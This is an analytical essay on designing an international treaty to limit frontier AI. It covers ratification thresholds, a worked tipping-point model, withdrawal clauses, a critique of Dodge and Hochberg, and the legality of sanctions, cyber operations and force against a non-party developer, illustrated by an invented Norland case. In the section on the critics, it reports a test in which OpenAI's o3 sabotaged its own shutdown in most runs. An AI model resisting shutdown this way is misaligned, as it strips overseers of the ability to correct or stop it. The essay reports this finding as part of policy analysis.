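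Computing capacity is even more concentrated than emissions. Nicolas Miailhe puts the United States' share at roughly 75 percent and China's at roughly 15 percent. On those figures, any required share above 25 percent gives the United States a veto, and one above 85 percent gives China a veto as well.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took the opposite approach and named no particular states. Its 65th ratification, in October 1996, started a 180-day countdown to its entry into force. If the United States stayed out, its chemical companies would face trade restrictions and its government would have no part in setting up the inspectorate. The Senate approved the convention five days before the deadline. This pressure worked, but the United States had helped write the treaty and already planned to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the case is weaker evidence of how a government that rejects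 the whole project would respond.

An AI treaty could set a different condition for each duty to take effect. Reporting and inspection could begin once 20 states had ratified, since they are useful even with partial membership. The training cap could take effect once the parties hosted 90 percent of the world's capacity, which would require both the United States and China. Until then, the coalition should not impose the cap on outside developers, because its own developers would not yet be bound by it.

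A capacity requirement alone would not be enough, because the states that make chips are mostly not the ones that use them. Drafters could add a second condition, that the parties and any chip-producing entities account for at least 80 percent of advanced chip output. That would bring Taiwan in, through the separate clause it needs, before the supply conditions applied. Drafters should annex each country's figures to the treaty, as the Kyoto negotiators did with emissions, and provide for yearly updates until the cap takes effect. Otherwise governments could argue indefinitely about whether they had reached the threshold.

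States that don't want to wait could waive the condition for themselves. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to take full effect only when every state in the region had ratified it. Most governments waived that requirement when they ratified, so the treaty was operating by 1969. Cuba was the last to ratify, in 2002.

### Finding the tipping point

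An example with invented figures shows how many parties a treaty needs before others want to join. The example has 20 equal states, none with a frontier developer, so G is zero. Compliance costs each party $10 billion a year. Membership brings it $2 billion in extra security and $2 billion in shared benefits, for a net cost of $6 billion. Parties do not trade AI goods and services with non-parties, and each lost trading partner costs a state $1 billion.

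If k states have joined, a state that stays out loses $k billion in trade. A state that joins pays the $6 billion and loses its trade with the 19 − k states still outside.

| Parties already | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Next state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 billion | $20 billion | Stay out |
| 10 | $10 billion | $15 billion | Stay out |
| 12 | $12 billion | $13 billion | Stay out |
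| 13 | $13 billion | $12 billion | Join |
| 16 | $16 billion | $9 billion | Join |
| 19 | $19 billion | $6 billion | Join |

The next state prefers to join once there are 13 parties. However, a treaty with exactly 13 is not yet stable, because each member has only 12 partners and would save $1 billion by leaving. The treaty should therefore take effect at the 14th ratification. States that ratify early then bear no costs while they wait, and every state still outside has a reason to join.

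Raising each party's shared benefits from $2 billion to $6 billion would lower the tipping point from 13 parties to 11. If compliance cost $24 billion instead of $10 billion, even the 20th state would refuse to join, much as most regions did in Nordhaus's model at a carbon price of $100 a ton. Real states have markets of very different sizes, so drafters would have to count market share instead of the number of parties. One party with half the world's AI customers could bring in more states than a dozen small ones.

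Penalties imposed before the tipping point reduce the early parties' trade without persuading other states to join. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling, avoids this problem. Its limits took effect in 2019, after 20 ratifications, but its ban on trade with non-parties won't start until 2033, and then only if at least 70 parties have ratified.

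A computer model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* supports the same order. The best policy in the model was to reward cooperation while it was rare, then switch to punishment once it reached a set level. According to the paper, climate negotiators probably could not follow this policy, because punishing states is so difficult. An AI coalition could punish states more easily by controlling the supply of chips, but only if the chip-making states had joined.

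### Sharing the benefits

Rewards matter most to states that have no AI industry to protect and little trade to lose. In the 1980s India planned to expand its production of CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* credits a combination of trade pressure, money and shared technology for bringing developing countries in. India joined in 1992, two years after the parties agreed to set up a fund for developing countries.

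The equivalent for AI could be computing time for universities and hospitals, cheap access to approved models, and money to set up a regulator. Published safety research gives states no reason to join, because anyone can use it. Under equal obligations, outside developers that comply can already get chips and customers, so the rewards reserved for parties would have to be mainly votes, money and public services.

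States need incentives to remain in a treaty and comply with it, as well as to join, according to earlier work cited in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*. The paper proposes a common fund that pays money back to members as they cut emissions. An AI treaty might require each party to deposit $10 billion on joining, then return $1 billion for each year in which inspectors confirmed its compliance. A state that left after three years of compliance would lose the remaining $7 billion. That could restrain a middle-sized country, but would be unlikely to restrain a government that expected to win a race for world leadership. Poorer states would need someone else to pay their deposits.

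### How easily a state can leave

Before joining a treaty, a government will ask how it can leave. An easy exit makes joining less risky but also makes every other party's promise less valuable.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for a cap on training computation. He assumes China and NATO members have joined, while some states with weaker but significant AI capabilities have not. He thinks the agreement should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

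A fixed end date reassures governments that fear permanent restrictions. But Finke points out that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing for a race. A party that wanted the race would only have to refuse every proposal and decline the extension.

Finke would also let a state withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a non-party that was far behind but then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke chose four months because one company has completed a frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

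The four-month figure works for a cap near today's frontier. An outsider could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days with about 1,000 H100s, which would fit in an existing building. Finke accepts that construction could be quicker under a lower limit. With a low cap, no practical notice period would be short enough, and the parties would have to rely on detecting the chips themselves.

*Article XV* of MIRI's draft treaty is designed to stop a state from leaving in order to race.

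| | Finke | *Article XV* |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, then new conditions, a two-year extension or an end | Unlimited |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Chips | No duty to give them up | Large clusters and chip-making equipment leave the country under supervision or become permanently unusable |
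| After leaving | Free to train | Still open to protective action if there is credible evidence of work on superintelligence |

The race model explains the disagreement. Between two parties, long notice is stabilising because it warns the rival and brings the leaver's chance of winning back towards 50 percent. But a party that leaves to compete with an outsider loses time to that outsider during the notice period. It would also gain nothing from using Article XV, since it would have to surrender the chips it needed to compete, so it might well break the treaty secretly instead.

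Whether a party should be able to leave when an outsider catches up depends on the danger. Building its own system may help a government that fears domination by a rival. But if the fear is that nobody can control such systems, a second project makes matters worse, and the government would do better to stay and help the coalition stop the first. The treaty could require the parties to hold an emergency meeting within two weeks of any report that an outsider is catching up. A party could then leave on four months' notice if the verification agency confirmed the outsider's project, and on twelve months' notice in every other case. Chips supplied under the treaty should remain under inspection either way.

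If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention generally bars a state from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider's progress might qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, which would be very hard to claim if the treaty had whole chapters on outside developers.

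### The argument that major powers should refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should reject any treaty of this kind. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. According to a note, the AI model Claude wrote most of the article's middle section, on the current state of AI.

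Their main argument is that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China would also gain from any rule that slowed everyone down, because it is behind in models and chips. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's arms control record as precedents. They add that a state that obeys a treaty loses the chance to learn about the weapons the treaty restricts.

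They also think verification is impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. They believe computing time, model parameters and talent cannot be inspected or capped. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips, computing services and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The claim about verification is hard to reconcile with that policy. To deny computing power to Chinese developers, the United States has to know where chips go and who rents them, which is much of what a treaty agency would need to know. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how poorly this tracking works now, with smuggling through Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. A treaty would add inspectors inside Chinese data centres, whom the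 United States cannot send under export controls alone. If the rule concerns the size of a training run, inspectors don't have to know what the model will be used for.

Their policy also has a time limit. They cite estimates that the West's control of key technologies will lose half its force in five to ten years, so even a government that shared their distrust might want to negotiate before then. The policy also doesn't address AI that escapes its developers' control, because denying chips to China does nothing about American systems. They report a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, or 7 of 100 when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, and they call controlling the spread of such technology "incredibly important".

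Their distrust of Chinese compliance is harder to answer. Researchers expect reliable checks on data centres to take years to develop, and until then a training cap would depend heavily on each government's good faith. Negotiators could partly answer the objection by starting inspections a year or two before any cap took effect, so that each side had seen the other's data centres before giving anything up.

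The rest of the disagreement is largely about which numbers to use in the race model. A government that values victory at 2 and estimates an 80 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe has an expected payoff of 1.52 from racing, so refusing the treaty is rational for it. If the other two figures stay the same, an equal agreement becomes the better choice only when the government believes the risk is above 37.5 percent.

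## What can lawfully be done when a developer refuses

Some governments will stay out of the treaty whatever its terms, and a developer in one of those states may also choose to do without the coalition's chips and customers. The coalition could respond in ways that range from publishing a finding to bombing a data centre. Whether a response is lawful depends mostly on whether it would break a duty the coalition's members owe to the developer's home state.

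### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the relevant rules in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply them as customary law.

Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as an embargo or the withdrawal of voluntary aid. According to teaching notes from Oxford University Press, it is lawful whether or not the target has done anything wrong. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to the target state, such as suspending a treaty with it. It is lawful only in response to an earlier breach by that state.

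A country outside the treaty breaches no legal obligation merely by hosting a developer that ignores the treaty, so coalition members must still keep their own obligations to that country when they respond. They can refuse visas to the developer's executives, because they never promised to admit them, but they can't bar the host country's airlines from landing if an aviation agreement gives those airlines landing rights.

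| Response | What the law requires when the developer is in a non-party |
|---|---|
| Public finding | No prior breach, but the finding must not accuse the host of violating a treaty it never joined |
| Loss of benefits | No prior breach, unless a trade agreement or contract guarantees the benefit |
| Visa and financial sanctions | Usually no prior breach, but some treaties protect entry or investment, and many national courts require a fair hearing |
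| Seizure of assets in party states | A basis in national law for company property, and usually a prior breach by the host for state property |
| Cyber operation | A prior breach by the host if the operation violates its rights, and effects below the level of force |
| Armed attack | Security Council authorisation, or self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack |

Seizing property is the riskiest of the peaceful measures. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the EU's highest court annulled a freeze on a man's assets because he had not been told the evidence against him, even though the freeze carried out a Security Council decision. A developer could make the same complaint. Permanent confiscation may also require compensation under an investment treaty, so a temporary freeze is safer. State property generally has immunity. Governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves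 in 2022, but they could cite the invasion of Ukraine, which is a much more serious offence than hosting a laboratory.

### When the host state has broken a duty

The legal position changes if the host state has itself accepted a duty. For example, if it countersigned an inspection agreement for one data centre and then expelled the inspectors, the other states in that agreement could take countermeasures. This is a strong reason to ask for the host's signature as well as the company's.

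Under the International Law Commission's conditions, the injured state must ask the host to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may freeze assets urgently if the money could otherwise disappear. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it should choose reversible steps. It must stop once the host has complied and repaired any harm. Chatham House notes that the United States disputed whether customary law contained all these conditions in addition to necessity and proportionality.

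A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. In the 1970s France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and a tribunal found that this was not clearly disproportionate. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. By those standards, suspending a research agreement would be a proportionate response to the expulsion of inspectors, but permanently disabling the host's data centres would not.

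A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk, because if a court later finds that the host state broke no duty, the state that responded is in breach.

### Whether customary law can fill the gap

The customary duty to prevent serious cross-border harm also binds states outside the treaty. If a state hosting a developer neglects that duty, it commits the breach that other states need before they can lawfully take countermeasures. But under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, which is too late for a coalition trying to avert a catastrophe. The coalition would have to rely on duties that apply earlier, such as the duty to assess risk. It could not enforce a cap on training this way, because customary law contains none.

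It is also unclear which states may respond. The right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, but a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone threatens every state equally. The International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, and called the practice limited and embryonic. It cites American measures against Uganda in 1978 as one example. Customary law is therefore more useful for responding to an AI-enabled attack on one country than for acting before a feared disaster.

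A state can plead necessity even if the other state has not breached an obligation. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and if doing so does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. The ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in the Danube case because the environmental danger was uncertain and not imminent, and Hungary had other ways to deal with it. A plea based on a forecast that a training run might produce an uncontrollable system would face the same objection while experts disagree about the danger.

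### Article XII of MIRI's draft

Article XII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone, "whether a Party or a non-Party", is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes.

The article also requires actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action.

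Several of these safeguards are weak. The usual order of steps does not apply in "time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any large training run. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused party five days to explain itself, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run in less than half that time. Either the United States or China could block an Executive Council finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a better arrangement, in which a 15-member council reviews the action and decides by majority.

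Article XII's wording about non-parties is also confused, because it refers to activities "in violation of" the draft's other articles, and a non-party cannot violate articles it never accepted. The *Tentative Draft* adds a presumption that any unauthorised work above its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a commercial model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 used.

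### Article XII and the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force. The Charter prevails over conflicting treaties, so the parties to an AI treaty cannot authorise one another to bomb a non-party. A non-party that was attacked would have its own right of self-defence and would not be bound by the parties' promise not to retaliate. Parties have at least agreed to the treaty's Article XII in advance, though lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent to future force against itself.

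MIRI bases Article XII on self-defence and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may justify striking first. But the right to self-defence in the UN Charter is a response to an armed attack. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes it as covering an actual or imminent attack, and even the word "imminent" is disputed. Training a model is neither an actual nor an imminent attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a possible weapons programme, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. If the law allowed a government to strike because it was convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone and that waiting for an attack would be pointless, each government could decide for itself which foreign laboratory was dangerous enough to destroy.

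The precedents cited for Article XII give it little legal support. One is the Security Council's power to authorise force. Authorisation would make the use of force lawful, but it is subject to the veto. Another is the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, but Iraq's disarmament duties came from Council resolutions. The third is the strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those strikes show that governments sometimes attack such programmes, but they do not establish that the law allows it.

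The law on cyber operations is less clear. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* finds that most of them, including the corruption of training data, would not amount to a use of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but no state has officially said so. Operations that fall short of force can still break other rules. France holds that a harmful intrusion into its networks can violate its sovereignty, whereas Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Both accept that a state may not coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, and sabotage meant to force a change of AI policy could well count as such coercion.

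Even in lawful self-defence, a state must use only necessary and proportionate force and obey the laws of war, according to the International Law Commission. Those laws permit attacks only on military objectives, and a data centre that trains a purely commercial model may not be one. Article XII's standard for limiting civilian harm, "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", is looser than the existing rule against disproportionate attacks.

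The harm could be widespread. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that a fire at one French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. After attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, some banks there reported outages. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that civilian technicians at a site with both civilian and military uses might lose their protection if they took a direct part in hostilities.

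### Whether threatening force helps

MIRI argues for writing force into the treaty because it believes governments would use force anyway once they understood the danger. An explicit article would let reckless developers know what to expect and let the coalition set limits to prevent abuse. MIRI presents the whole draft as a way to avoid war, because inspections and dispute procedures give frightened governments other steps to take before they attack. The threat of force is aimed mainly at leaders who think superintelligence would benefit them and who would not be swayed by warnings about extinction.

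The threat could also backfire. A nuclear-armed non-party might retaliate against a strike on its leading laboratory, and a weaker state would have good reason to hide its chips. After the Osirak bombing, Iraq continued its weapons work in a larger secret programme. Dispersing an AI project into small, unmarked buildings would be easier than hiding a reactor, and it would prevent detection by the satellites the coalition relies on when it has no inspectors.

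Research on deterrence suggests when a threat of sabotage might work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each great power holds back because it expects rivals to disable any project that endangers them. They say they are describing existing incentives, not calling for attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea against critics and argue that the right measures could make the standoff stable.

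According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state that threatens sabotage needs a clear limit it can monitor, the ability to disrupt a project, and the will to do so. The laboratory's security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but weak enough for a foreign government to watch the work and sabotage it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that this approach assumes a stage at which outsiders can notice progress and interrupt it before it leads to systems smarter than humans.

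A treaty could help by defining the limit and improving the monitoring, but a developer that expects sabotage will strengthen its defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. The coalition would then have to threaten strikes it might not dare to carry out, or make no threat.

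### What pressure did to North Korea and Iran

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology, but the two countries' records support a narrower conclusion.

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty position | Left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 | Still a party |
| Main pressure | UN sanctions from 2006, tightened until 2017 | UN sanctions from 2006, sabotage, and air strikes in 2025 |
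| Best result | Temporary freezes | Verified limits under a 2015 agreement |
| Later position | Six nuclear tests and an estimated 50 warheads by 2025 | Bombed sites still closed to inspectors in January 2026 |

Sanctions severely damaged North Korea's economy, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that they were not enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Enforcement also weakened over time. In 2024 Russia, by then buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. A coalition enforcing an AI treaty could lose a great power's support in the same way.

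Pressure on Iran achieved more when it was combined with an offer. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and admitted more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

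Sabotage and bombing delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but the bombing also ended the inspections that had tracked its uranium. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced, and the strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. European governments brought the UN sanctions back in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. MIRI states as fact that Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons, but American intelligence had judged in March 2025 that it was not. A coalition could easily face the same uncertainty about the purpose of an AI project.

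An AI developer outside the treaty may be easier to pressure economically than either country, because it needs a steady supply of foreign chips. It would be harder to set back by force, because the model's parameters fit on a few hard drives and a copy kept elsewhere could survive the bombing of a data centre.

### One case from suspicion to decision

In this invented example, a company in Norland, which is not a party to the treaty, secretly starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 3,000 H100s that it bought through resellers. At the usual rate, the run will pass the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on the eighth day and finish on the 39th. The coalition has agreed in advance how much evidence each response requires, and it applies the same standards to its own developers.

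| Standard of evidence | Permitted response |
|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Questions, and a ten-day hold on new deliveries |
| More likely than not | Suspension of benefits and visas |
| Clear and convincing | Public finding that the developer exceeded the cap, and a temporary asset freeze |

On day 3, a reseller's records and a former engineer point to the cluster. The verification agency has reasonable suspicion, so it writes to the company and Norland's government to request the chip logs and gives them five days to reply. Suppliers pause new deliveries.

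On day 9, the company replies that it is modelling the weather but sends no logs, and Norland refuses a visit. Neither refusal breaches a duty or is enough evidence that a banned run is more likely than not, so the agency lists the site as unverified and the company keeps its existing benefits for now.

On **day 14**, a court in a party state approves a search of backups the company has stored with a cloud firm there. The saved copies of the model indicate that training used about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agency gives the company a summary of the evidence and three days to answer.

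On day 18, a panel that includes two experts from non-parties considers the reply. The company claims that the copies come from several small runs, but their hashes form one continuous sequence. The panel finds clear and convincing evidence that the company has exceeded the cap.

On day 20, the coalition's governments meet and publish the finding. They end chip sales and cloud services to the company, refuse visas to its directors, and freeze its accounts in party states for 60 days. They exempt a hospital that uses one of the company's older models. All of these measures are retorsion or ordinary national law.

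One government also wants to suspend its aviation agreement with Norland, and another proposes corrupting the training run with a cyber attack. The legal adviser objects to both. Norland has accepted no duty under the treaty, and a claim under customary law would be weak because Norland has had little time to respond to evidence of danger. There is also no good evidence of an imminent catastrophe, because models of this size have been in public use for years. A proposal to the Security Council fails because a permanent member protects Norland.

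The run therefore finishes on day 39. Lawful pressure has come too late to stop it, though the company now has no coalition suppliers and no access to its money in party states. Under the coalition's offer, if the company seals the new model, opens all its sites and accepts the cap, it gets its accounts back after 30 days of verified compliance, its customers after three months and new chips after a year. The coalition also asks Norland to countersign the inspection agreement. If Norland signs and later expels the inspectors, the other states in that agreement can take countermeasures that were not available on day 20.

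The decision could have been different if the model had disabled hospitals in a party state and Norland had knowingly let the attack continue. That state would then have had a claim against Norland under customary law and could have taken countermeasures. If the damage had been comparable to that of a military attack, the state might also have had a right to use force in self-defence, limited to what was needed to stop the attack.
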